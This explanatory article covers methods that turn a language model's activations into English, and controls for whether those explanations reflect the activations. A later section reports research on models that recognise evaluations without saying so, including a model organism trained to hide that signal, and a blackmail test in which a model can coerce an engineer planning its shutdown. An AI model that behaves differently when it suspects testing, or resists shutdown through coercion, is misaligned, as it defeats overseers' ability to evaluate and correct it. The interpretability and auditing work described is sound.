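# Testing whether a natural-language explanation of a model's internals depends on those internals

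## How activations are turned into words, and where the words can come from

Activation verbalization is an area of AI interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Its methods turn the numbers that a language model computes while processing a text into ordinary English, because people can't read the raw numbers. Researchers who audit models for safety hope that these explanations will reveal things missing from a model's visible output, such as a goal its developers never intended or an internal sign that the model has recognised a conversation as a test.

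Another language model usually writes the explanation of a model's internal state, and language models produce fluent, specific, plausible English about almost anything. The explanation may report what the state contains, or it may be a good guess by a model that made little or no use of the state. To tell which, we need to know how the explanation was produced and what other information the explaining model had.

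### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain, each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude) has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies remembered facts. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there:

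vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. An activation, written h, is its value at one layer for one token. Because h is a sum, it can mix different kinds of information, such as the identity of the current token, information about earlier tokens, facts added by the MLPs, and information used to predict the next word. Attention in these models only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation can't contain information from tokens that come after it. The activation at the last word of a sentence can therefore contain information about the whole sentence.

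*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which a second model has to name the country that a person called Alice comes from. In a more detailed version of that example, a model processes the sentence "Alice laced up her skates for the hockey game", and a researcher copies h from a middle layer at the last word. The model's training data included a biography that describes this Alice as Canadian, but the sentence doesn't mention her nationality. The researcher then asks the second model, "Which country is she from?"

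The model that processed the sentence is the target model. The model that writes the answer is the verbalizer, V. It receives the activation together with an interpretation prompt q, here the question about Alice, and it produces a text z:

z = V(h, q)

Most verbalizers sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same h and q can give a somewhat different z on each run. V is a language model with billions of trained weights, and these weights shape z as much as h and q do, although the formula does not list them as inputs.

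### Five ways of producing a description

The easiest way to build a V is to use the target model itself, without further training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on the original text, copies h, and starts a second run on another prompt. Partway through the second run, it replaces the vector at one position with h, which is called patching, and lets the computation continue. One of its prompts, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", is meant to make the model repeat whatever is now at the question mark. For Alice, the prompt might be "The country X comes from is", with h in place of X. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) does much the same with a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message".

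An advantage of patching is that the second run receives information about the original sentence only through h. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the computation after the patch can add information that h did not hold. One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell what came from h and what was added later. They took activations at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, and the descriptions went from "Great Britain" through "the Great Depression" to Alexander himself. They interpret this as the model gradually resolving whom the name refers to. They may well be right, but a language model might also generate "Great Britain" if it had received little more than the word "Great".

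Ordinary models are not trained to decode bare activations, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained one to do it. Each training example consisted of an activation, a question about it, and the right answer. To be sure of the right answer, they put an instruction in the target model's prompt, such as to write with a touch of hubris, and then asked about the assistant's style. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training data to about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions, added yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets ("Is this sentiment positive?"), and added the task of predicting the words that came before or after the activation. The resulting model is called an activation oracle, a verbalizer that accepts any question.

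The oracle's prompt for Alice would contain the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. Early in the oracle's computation, h enters at the placeholder. If p is the oracle's own vector at that position, the new vector is

p′ = p + ‖p‖ · h / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The oracle thus receives the direction of h, rescaled to match p, and never learns how long h was. It can also take a whole sequence of activations, as Pan and colleagues' decoder does, which gives it more of the original sentence to work with than the single activation that Patchscopes and SelfIE patch in.

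*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained together. A verbalizer describes h, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector that should be close to h. The prompt q is always the same request for four or five snippets of text describing the vector, so a researcher can't ask a specific question. For Alice, the output might mention a sports story, a female protagonist and the likely next sentence, but it may or may not mention Canada. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training objective does not require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to h. It stays readable largely because both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts before the joint training. A penalty then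 discourages large departures from the style of those summaries.

Another method is to ask the target model a follow-up question in the chat, which requires no access to its internals and no extraction of h. The argument for this method relies on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model, under the right prompting, can draw on internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. The target receives the sentence about Alice and then the question, and its reply depends on both and on everything it computes while processing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a drawback in this, because a follow-up question allows the model to make new inferences from the full text, including ones it had not made when it first processed that text. For example, the target may work out Alice's country only when asked about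 it.

The remaining family of methods labels parts of the model rather than whole activations. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so much recent work instead labels features, which are directions in the space of activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features by rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. In the standard pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model reads sample texts that strongly activate a neuron or feature, then proposes a label. Another model uses the label to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on new texts, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

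The labelling model therefore receives only excerpts, not h. If the sentence about Alice activates a feature labelled "Canadian people", a labelling pipeline produced that label earlier from other sentences, and the researcher infers Alice's nationality from it.

### Where the answer "Canada" can come from

Suppose the verbalizer answers "Canada". The answer is correct, and it could have arisen in at least four ways.

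Most users hope that the words come from the target model's own knowledge, encoded in h. In that case, some MLP retrieved the fact from the biography while the model was processing the word "Alice" and added it to the residual stream. Attention then carried it to the last word, where the verbalizer decoded it.

But h also carries traces of the sentence. A verbalizer might recover "Alice", "skates" and "hockey" from it and answer from those words, as a person who had only the sentence would. This is called text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the usual objection to methods of this kind. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name it as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. Training even encourages oracles to do it, because one of their tasks is to write out the words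 that preceded the activation. NLAs are less able to do it, because their descriptions are fewer than 500 tokens long and often too short to reproduce the whole text behind the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still find them quoting whole sentences from the input.

Text inversion need not be word for word. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an awkward intermediate case in a post on activation oracles. A target model may have registered various properties of a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself, from clues that were all in h. Similarly, in the Alice example, the activation may contain skates and hockey but not Canada.

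The question supplies information too. "Which country is she from?" implies a woman who comes from exactly one country, and that the answer is a country's name. A verbalizer that received random numbers in place of h could still reply "Canada" with some chance of being right. "Is she Canadian?" would already contain the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested oracles they had trained, simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. They give more weight to unprompted descriptions because an oracle asked whether a model has represented its user as Russian can guess, while an NLA has no such cue. The NLA's fixed prompt is not perfectly neutral, though, because it specifies four or five snippets however much or little h contains.

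Finally, the words can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Like any large language model, it has presumably learned to associate hockey with Canada from its training data. The problem is worse when the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, as is common, because the copy has learned from the same biography. It needs only the name "Alice" from h and can supply the rest from its own weights. Li and colleagues centre their criticism on this problem: the target's knowledge and the verbalizer's knowledge lead to the same word, so checking whether the word is true cannot show which of them produced it.

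The words can come from the verbalizer's habits as well as from facts it knows. Language models tend to continue whatever they have begun to write. Chen and colleagues give the example of an embedding, another word for an activation, whose description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest because it followed from those two words. Other habits come from the verbalizer's training. In one evaluation by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, oracles first trained on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the earlier text. The same researchers say that the prompt for the summaries behind their NLAs "deliberately leads the witness", because it told Claude to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. They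 accept that this brings unknown biases into the descriptions.

Readers can't tell from an answer's wording where its content came from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle replies in plain text with no sign of how certain it is. If the verbalizer adds that Alice grew up in Saskatoon, and neither the activation nor the sentence supports this, the addition is a confabulation, but it will be as fluent and specific as the rest of the answer.

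### Faithful, plausible, and three separate questions

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it correctly reports what the model's internals hold or do. "Canada" is a plausible answer for a hockey player whatever h contains. A faithful explanation can be factually wrong, because faithfulness is judged against the target model rather than the world. If the biography had wrongly said Alice was Finnish, and h carried that error, the faithful answer would be "Finland". A verbalizer that wrote "Canada" would then be unfaithful, even though Alice is Canadian.

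Researchers use the word differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, asking whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, but not whether the description covers what the model goes on to compute. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider that coverage essential. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle puts into words, so an answer that leaves out Canada does not show that Canada is missing from h.

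"Is it faithful?" is therefore too coarse a question for any one experiment, and it helps to break it up.

One test keeps the question about the country fixed and replaces h with an activation from "Keiko tied her belt before the judo final". If the answer switches from "Canada" to "Japan", it depends on the activation and not only on the wording of the question. A verbalizer that ignores h would fail this test. But a person who had only the two sentences would make the same switch, so text inversion would give the same result.

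To test whether the description contains information that the input text lacks, we have to remove the mention of hockey from the input. Suppose the sentence is "Alice closed the door and sat down", and that no reader, human or machine, could name her country from it more often than chance without having read the biography. Suppose also that the verbalizer has not read the biography. If the verbalizer still answers "Canada", the country must have come from the target through h.

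Even so, the information might not be privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. They use the term for information that one can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. A researcher could perhaps have learned it by asking the target, "Where is Alice from?" The definition better fits model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known secret. Karvonen and colleagues work with one kind that gives hints about a secret word but has been trained never to state it. The word is absent from the input, and asking for it directly does not normally reveal it.

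A description can report information that the target model doesn't use. When the target continues the sentence about the closed door, it writes "at the kitchen table". Alice's nationality may have been in the residual stream throughout, retrieved automatically at her name, without affecting any of those words. Barez and colleagues make the general point about probes (small classifiers that read one property off an activation), noting that a representation can contain information that later computation never uses. If the sentence had been "Alice handed over her passport, which was issued by", the country would matter, and changing it inside the model ought to change the next word.

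A model may also use information that is explicit in the input text. The hockey in the original sentence very likely affects how the target continues the story, so a description that mentions hockey reports content the target uses but adds nothing to the information already in the sentence. A verbalizer could also have guessed "hockey" from a leading question without decoding h. The target would still use what the description reports, but the description would not depend on the activation.

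## Removing, swapping or steering the activation

To find out whether a verbalizer is only guessing from the question, a researcher can keep the question fixed, change the activation and see how much worse the answers get. The size of the drop is the dependence gap. If h is the real activation, h′ is a substitute, and s scores each answer between 0 and 1, then

dependence gap = average of s(V(h, q)) − average of s(V(h′, q))

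Each average covers many prompts and several sampled answers per prompt. A gap near zero means the verbalizer would have scored about as well without the activation.

Verbalizers seldom decline to answer, so getting an answer from one tells us very little. Karvonen and colleagues observe that their oracles often answer even with low confidence. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave several verbalizers a single activation from the end of a short text and asked about the text's gist and details. With activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Patchscopes answered 98.9% of the questions but scored 0.027 out of 1, and LatentQA answered all of them but scored 0.475.

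Patchscopes scores 0.027 on this task, and no substitute can score below zero, so its dependence gap is at most 0.027. LatentQA's gap can't be determined from its score of 0.475 alone. Some of that score may come from questions that give away part of their answers, and measuring how much requires testing a substitute.

### What to put in place of the activation

The simplest method is to delete the activation's placeholder from the verbalizer's prompt and ask the question by itself. The resulting score measures how well the verbalizer can answer using only the wording of the question and its own general knowledge. But the prompt now has a different form from the prompts the verbalizer was trained on, and that alone may lower the score.

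Substituting a zero vector for the activation h keeps the form of the prompt but removes the activation's content. The effect depends on how the verbalizer takes in activations. An activation oracle adds a rescaled copy of h to its own vector at the placeholder, so adding zero leaves the ordinary placeholder, which the oracle has processed as text. (The rescaling formula divides by the length of h, so the code needs a special rule for zero vectors.) Patchscopes and NLAs replace the vector at the placeholder, so they are left with an all-zero vector that no real text would produce.

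The mean activation over many texts keeps whatever all activations have in common, which can be a lot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes raw activations from a model's replies as dominated by structure that all replies share. If a verbalizer scores well with the mean, it needs only shared information, such as the fact that the text is an English-language chat.

Norm-matched noise is a random vector with the same length as h. It controls for the disturbance that any vector of that length would cause. The noise needs to be matched for Patchscopes, which inserts h at its original length, but not for an oracle, which rescales every vector it receives. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given activation, so noise is almost perpendicular to everything the verbalizer saw in training.

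The last substitute, used in the swap test, is an activation from another prompt, taken at the same layer and a comparable position. It is the fairest replacement because it looks like any other activation and differs only in content.

Zeros and noise can exaggerate the gap because verbalizers behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a word's vector with a middle-layer activation in the input to an untrained copy of the target model, the copy wrote nonsense, which they attribute to its never having encountered such an input. Noise is similarly unfamiliar to a trained verbalizer. If the verbalizer responds with nonsense, it fails questions it could have guessed correctly from the wording, and the gap then includes those lost guesses as well as the information that h supplied.

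### A swap test on two prompts

Take Alice's hockey sentence and Keiko's judo sentence from the previous section, again with the question "Which country is she from?" An answer for Alice's prompt scores 1 if it is "Canada", and an answer for Keiko's scores 1 if it is "Japan". Suppose that the verbalizer answers ten times with each activation and produces these counts, which are invented:

| Activation supplied | "Canada" | "Japan" | Anything else |
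|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Keiko's | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Norm-matched noise | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the real activations, the verbalizer is right 8 times out of 10 for Alice and 6 out of 10 for Keiko, an average of 0.70. After the swap, Alice's prompt gets Keiko's activation and scores 0.3, while Keiko's prompt gets Alice's and scores 0. The average falls to 0.15, so the dependence gap is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

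Substituting the mean activation gives a score of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 and a gap of 0.45. Substituting noise gives a score of 0 and a gap of 0.70. The same verbalizer therefore has three different gaps on the same two prompts, so a reported gap means little unless the researcher also says what the substitute was.

The swap gives a larger gap than the mean activation here because Keiko's activation pushes the verbalizer towards a wrong answer. The effect is strongest on yes/no questions. A perfect verbalizer that receives an activation from the opposite class is wrong every time, so its gap is 1. With an uninformative substitute, it would be right half the time, so its gap would be 0.5. Pairing prompts at random can instead shrink the gap. If a third of the people in the test set are Canadian, Alice's partner may be one of them, and the swapped activation would still yield "Canada".

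In the table, the verbalizer also says "Canada" three times out of ten for a judo player and four times for the mean activation, so some of Alice's eight correct answers are probably a default. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for such defaults in a set of model organisms, each with its own word to find, by counting how often the descriptions for each organism mention the other organisms' words. These false mentions are rare, except for "book" and "song", which turn up for many organisms. A correct "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct mention of a word that rarely turns up falsely.

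Some versions of the swap need no question and no answer key. Zhao and colleagues count how often their system writes exactly the same text for two different inputs, and find that it never does so more than 0.4% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter check, in which a model had to match a description to its activation from among 40 candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. In the same paper, rebuilding an activation from the description of a different one increases the error by 23.86 degrees, measured as an angle between vectors, while putting one false claim into the right description increases it by only 0.06 degrees. The descriptions depend on their activations, but that is almost no evidence that any single claim in them is true.

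Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a swap during training to choose how strongly to scale the activations that enter an NLA. For each candidate scale, they train one verbalizer with the correct labels and another with randomised labels, then compare the final losses, which measure how badly each predicts its training text. A verbalizer that ignored its activations would have the same loss in both cases, so they choose the scale with the largest difference. They call the measure imperfect because a larger scale can also change the loss before training starts.

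### When the gap is small

A small gap may mean that h lacks the information, or that the verbalizer fails to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* contains a clear case of the second. Its target models each hide a secret word. For targets that gave hints and were trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the word in 94% of cases. An oracle trained on a target with the same secret word named it in only 35%. Oracles trained on targets with different words named it in 71%, so training on altered models explains only part of the drop. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to write it, so the information was present.

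One plausible reason is that the word had left a trace in every activation the oracle trained on. A trace that is always present doesn't help distinguish one training answer from another, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

Untrained verbalizers can also fail when the prompt leads strongly to one continuation, because the model may write it whatever h contains. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the injected activation in Patchscopes. Their own method avoids free generation by drawing up a list of candidate concepts, partly from the source text, and ranking them by how well each matches the activation. Because the text influences the list, they also keep the list fixed while changing only the activation, and find that the ranking depends on the activation.

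### Replacing the trained network with a random one

The substitutes described so far remove from h both the input text and everything the target computed from it. An untrained network can separate the two. Its weights are random, so it has learned no facts or grammar, but its activations still depend on the input text. If explanations of an untrained network score as well as explanations of a trained one, the score doesn't measure anything the trained network learned.

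Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on the labelling pipelines for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the model's weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, they ran the trained model on input vectors of fresh random noise, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

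They trained new sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a label for every feature. It then used only the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. The score was the AUROC, or AUC, the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

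The trained and random networks scored far closer to each other than to the noise control, across model sizes and layers. An example from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model suggests why. One feature responded to the word "trainers" in three texts, which were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so a feature can pick it out, and a label that mentions the word will predict the feature well even if the network doesn't represent the word's meaning.

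Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, the features of later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random networks they still respond mostly to one token or a few. The average label score does not show this difference. The researchers say that sparse autoencoders may well capture things a trained network has learned, but they object to treating a high average score as proof.

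In the later *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. They trained autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction was a fixed random vector. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behaviour.

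Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. In their more realistic setting, with some features far more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

Both studies weaken the usual interpretation of a good label score, because a label may accurately describe when a feature is active even if the feature is an arbitrary direction or the network has learned nothing. The results don't apply directly to oracles and NLAs, which describe whole activations. Feeding a random network's activations to an existing oracle wouldn't work as a test, because they would be as unlike the oracle's training data as noise. The fair comparison would be to train a new oracle on the random network,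 as Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders.

### Adding a known concept

Instead of replacing h, a researcher can add something to it and look for the addition in the description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with 58 concepts, adapted from earlier work on whether models notice concepts injected into themselves. For each concept, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of passages, and the contrast between the activations for the two sides of the pairs gave a direction v for the concept. They then ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 unrelated web documents and changed the activation at every position of layer 12:

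h ← h + α · m · v

Here v has length 1, m is the median length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The model finished its computation from the altered activations, an NLA described the result, and another model judged whether the description was noticeably about the concept. Bazzani and Mossing had checked beforehand that adding each vector made Qwen talk about its concept, and they dropped xylophones because that vector did not.

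The correct answer in this test doesn't depend on the document. If the NLA mentions the ocean while Qwen reads a page about tax law, the word can't have come from the page, and the NLA's fixed prompt doesn't hint at it. The natural baseline is how often the NLA mentions the same concept when α is zero.

At the standard strength of α = 1, the intervention is large because the added vector is as long as a typical activation. If the two are roughly perpendicular, the added vector accounts for about half of the squared length of their sum. Success at this strength doesn't show that an NLA would detect a weakly represented thought.

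The result depends on the layer that the NLA reads. Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA was trained only on activations from layer 24, but it reported the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. The vector is added at layer 12, and every later layer adds its output to the residual stream, so by layer 24 the concept is probably a smaller part of the total or has changed form. An auditor who read only layer 24 could miss a concept that the NLA would report from layer 18. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 together is more sensitive, which Bazzani and Mossing say is unsurprising because the injection happens at layer 12.

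They also found that the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts after a short final phase of training that rewarded claims that fit the document and penalised claims that didn't. The same training made its descriptions of the text substantially more accurate. The NLA may have learned to favour what the text supports, which doesn't include injected concepts. Researchers who judge NLAs only by the accuracy of their claims about the input could therefore end up selecting ones that are less sensitive to injected concepts.

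### Steering a model's sense of being tested

An injected concept such as the ocean is easy to define but of little interest to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar approach to studying whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents its situation as a test. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and may not mention that it has noticed. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too.

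To score a transcript, they pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, run the NLA on each one, and have a grader model decide whether the description refers to being evaluated. The grader counts "This is a safety evaluation context" but not a remark that a question looks like an exam. They mark the transcript as aware if at least one description counts. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

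They first compared evaluations with real use. Among 50 control transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the grader flagged 2, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as a rough noise floor. NLA-measured test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

With 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that only just passes 5% isn't clearly above the floor. Counting a transcript as aware when just one token in 50 is flagged also magnifies small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, and if it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, nearly 40% would.

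In the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. They then added or subtracted this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. Measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it on all six evaluations, including two tests of academic knowledge on which the model never mentioned being tested. They also reanalysed earlier runs that used increasing amounts of subtraction on nine other evaluations. On six of these, there was almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, measured and spoken awareness both fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

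A graded response of this kind is better evidence than a single swap, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to raise the measure under steering in one direction and lower it under steering in the other. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may just be describing that vector. That would show that the NLA can read this direction in an activation, but not that the steered model had come to believe anything.

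For the last comparison, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. This intervention changes the text and doesn't edit the activations directly, so an NLA that only recognised exam-like wording would produce the same pattern.

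The blackmail evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, is the exception to the general trend. In this evaluation, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention testing even on tokens right next to the model's remarks about it.

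Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that measured awareness and the model's actual credence are "directionally related", but they offer no evidence that the measure is calibrated. A measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend the measure for comparing evaluations or conditions.

Detecting the state on a single prompt is harder than detecting a shift in an average. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gives a label for every prompt. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of replies normally, in 94.3% when the model was told in the system prompt that this was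 an evaluation, and in none when it was told that it wasn't. Steering with a vector also changed the rate, to 40.8% in one direction and 0.2% in the other.

Yet none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested linear probes, activation oracles and a technique that translates activations into likely words, but not NLAs. The oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks when asked the question that worked best for it out of 18. The same model without oracle training reached 0.580 with its own best question, a difference of about 0.05. It scored only 0.362 with the oracle's best question, but that gap of 0.27 probably overstates the benefit of the training because the researchers chose the question to suit the oracle.

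Reversing the untrained model's ranking would raise its AUC from 0.362 to 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632, so its low score isn't a sign of missing information. A baseline can score badly because its ranking is backwards, and subtracting its score then produces a gap that has little to do with how much information it had.

### What a large gap establishes

If a verbalizer's score falls sharply when another natural activation replaces the real one, its answers depend on the activation. But text inversion can pass the same test. In Zhao and colleagues' system, one model reconstructs the input text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers from the reconstructed text alone. This system scored 0.608 on the Llama activations, well above LatentQA's 0.475. Given a different activation, it would reconstruct a different text and change its answers, so it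 would have a large dependence gap even though every answer comes from recovered text.

Injecting a concept that is absent from the document doesn't settle whether a verbalizer does more than reconstruct text. Adding the concept of the ocean to an activation makes it resemble the activation of a text about the ocean, so a verbalizer that had only learned to reconstruct texts might well mention the ocean.

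## Answering from the input text alone

A verbalizer that merely recovers the input text can pass a swap test. To find out whether it does more than that, a researcher can give the text itself to an ordinary language model T, together with the question, and see how well T answers without any activation. This is the text-only baseline. If x is the input text, then

text gap = average of s(V(h, q)) − average of s(T(x, q))

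A verbalizer without the activation has only the question, whereas T also has everything the target model read. Suppose a test contains a hundred sentences like the one about Alice's hockey game. The verbalizer names the right country for 80 of them with the activation and for 20 without it, so the dependence gap is 0.60. If T names the right country for 78 after reading the sentences, the text gap is only 0.02. The verbalizer's answers depend heavily on the activations, but a researcher could have got almost as many correct answers by showing the sentences to an ordinary model.

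The size of the gap depends on T, since a stronger model can infer more from the same text. An untrained copy of the verbalizer is a sensible choice because the two have much the same general knowledge.

### Six tasks that don't need an activation

Li and colleagues ran this baseline on six sets of questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. In each, the target reads a text fragment that mentions, say, the iPhone 4s, and the verbalizer has to complete a phrase such as "The company which developed". The answer counts as correct if its first 20 tokens include "Apple".

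They tested Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the procedure Pan and colleagues use to train their LatentQA decoder. LIT receives the activations of every token in the fragment, while Patchscopes receives only one. The same model served as target, verbalizer and T. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, LIT averaged 0.61, Patchscopes 0.27 and the baseline 0.68.

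Patchscopes did badly despite a generous scoring rule. For each question, Li and colleagues patched the activation into each layer of the verbalizer separately, which gives 32 outputs for Llama, and counted the question as correct if any output contained the answer. The baseline had only one attempt. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When they ran the same experiment sequentially instead of in parallel across several processors, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the baseline.

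LIT and the baseline nearly tie on Llama when scores are averaged across tasks, but this average gives a task with 36 questions the same weight as one with 1,344. LIT was significantly better than the baseline on the two largest tasks, which ask for an athlete's position and sport. Weighting every question equally gives LIT about 0.71 and the baseline 0.66. On Ministral, the baseline stays ahead under this weighting, by about 0.69 to 0.66.

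LIT's lead on athletes is weak evidence that it read information from the activations that was missing from the text. LIT learned in training to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

Li and colleagues also found that LIT sometimes took its answer from the question. One input was a fragment about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When told in the prompt that the official currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was the shekel, although both the text and the activations pointed to New Zealand.

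### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The baseline shows that the text is enough to answer these questions, but a verbalizer never receives the text. It could use the text only if the activations preserve it. Li and colleagues tested whether they do in a second experiment on Llama.

They first trained an inverter, a model that receives activations and must write out the text that produced them. The training texts were 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO, with activations taken from layer 15. One version received the activations of all tokens, as LIT does, and another received only the last token's activation, which is closer to what Patchscopes receives.

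Next, they ran the target on the fragments from the six tasks, which the inverter had not seen in training, and had the inverter rebuild each fragment. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100. With all the activations, the inverter scored 95, recovering the text almost word for word. With one activation, the better of two inverters scored only 13. It typically kept the sentence structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

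Finally, they gave the rebuilt text and the question to a Llama model that received no activations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other methods.

| Task | Questions | Original text | LIT | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Country of a food | 36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
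| Position of an athlete | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Sport of an athlete | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The text rebuilt from all activations is a nearly perfect copy of the original and works just as well. LIT therefore has access to essentially the whole fragment and could answer by reading it.

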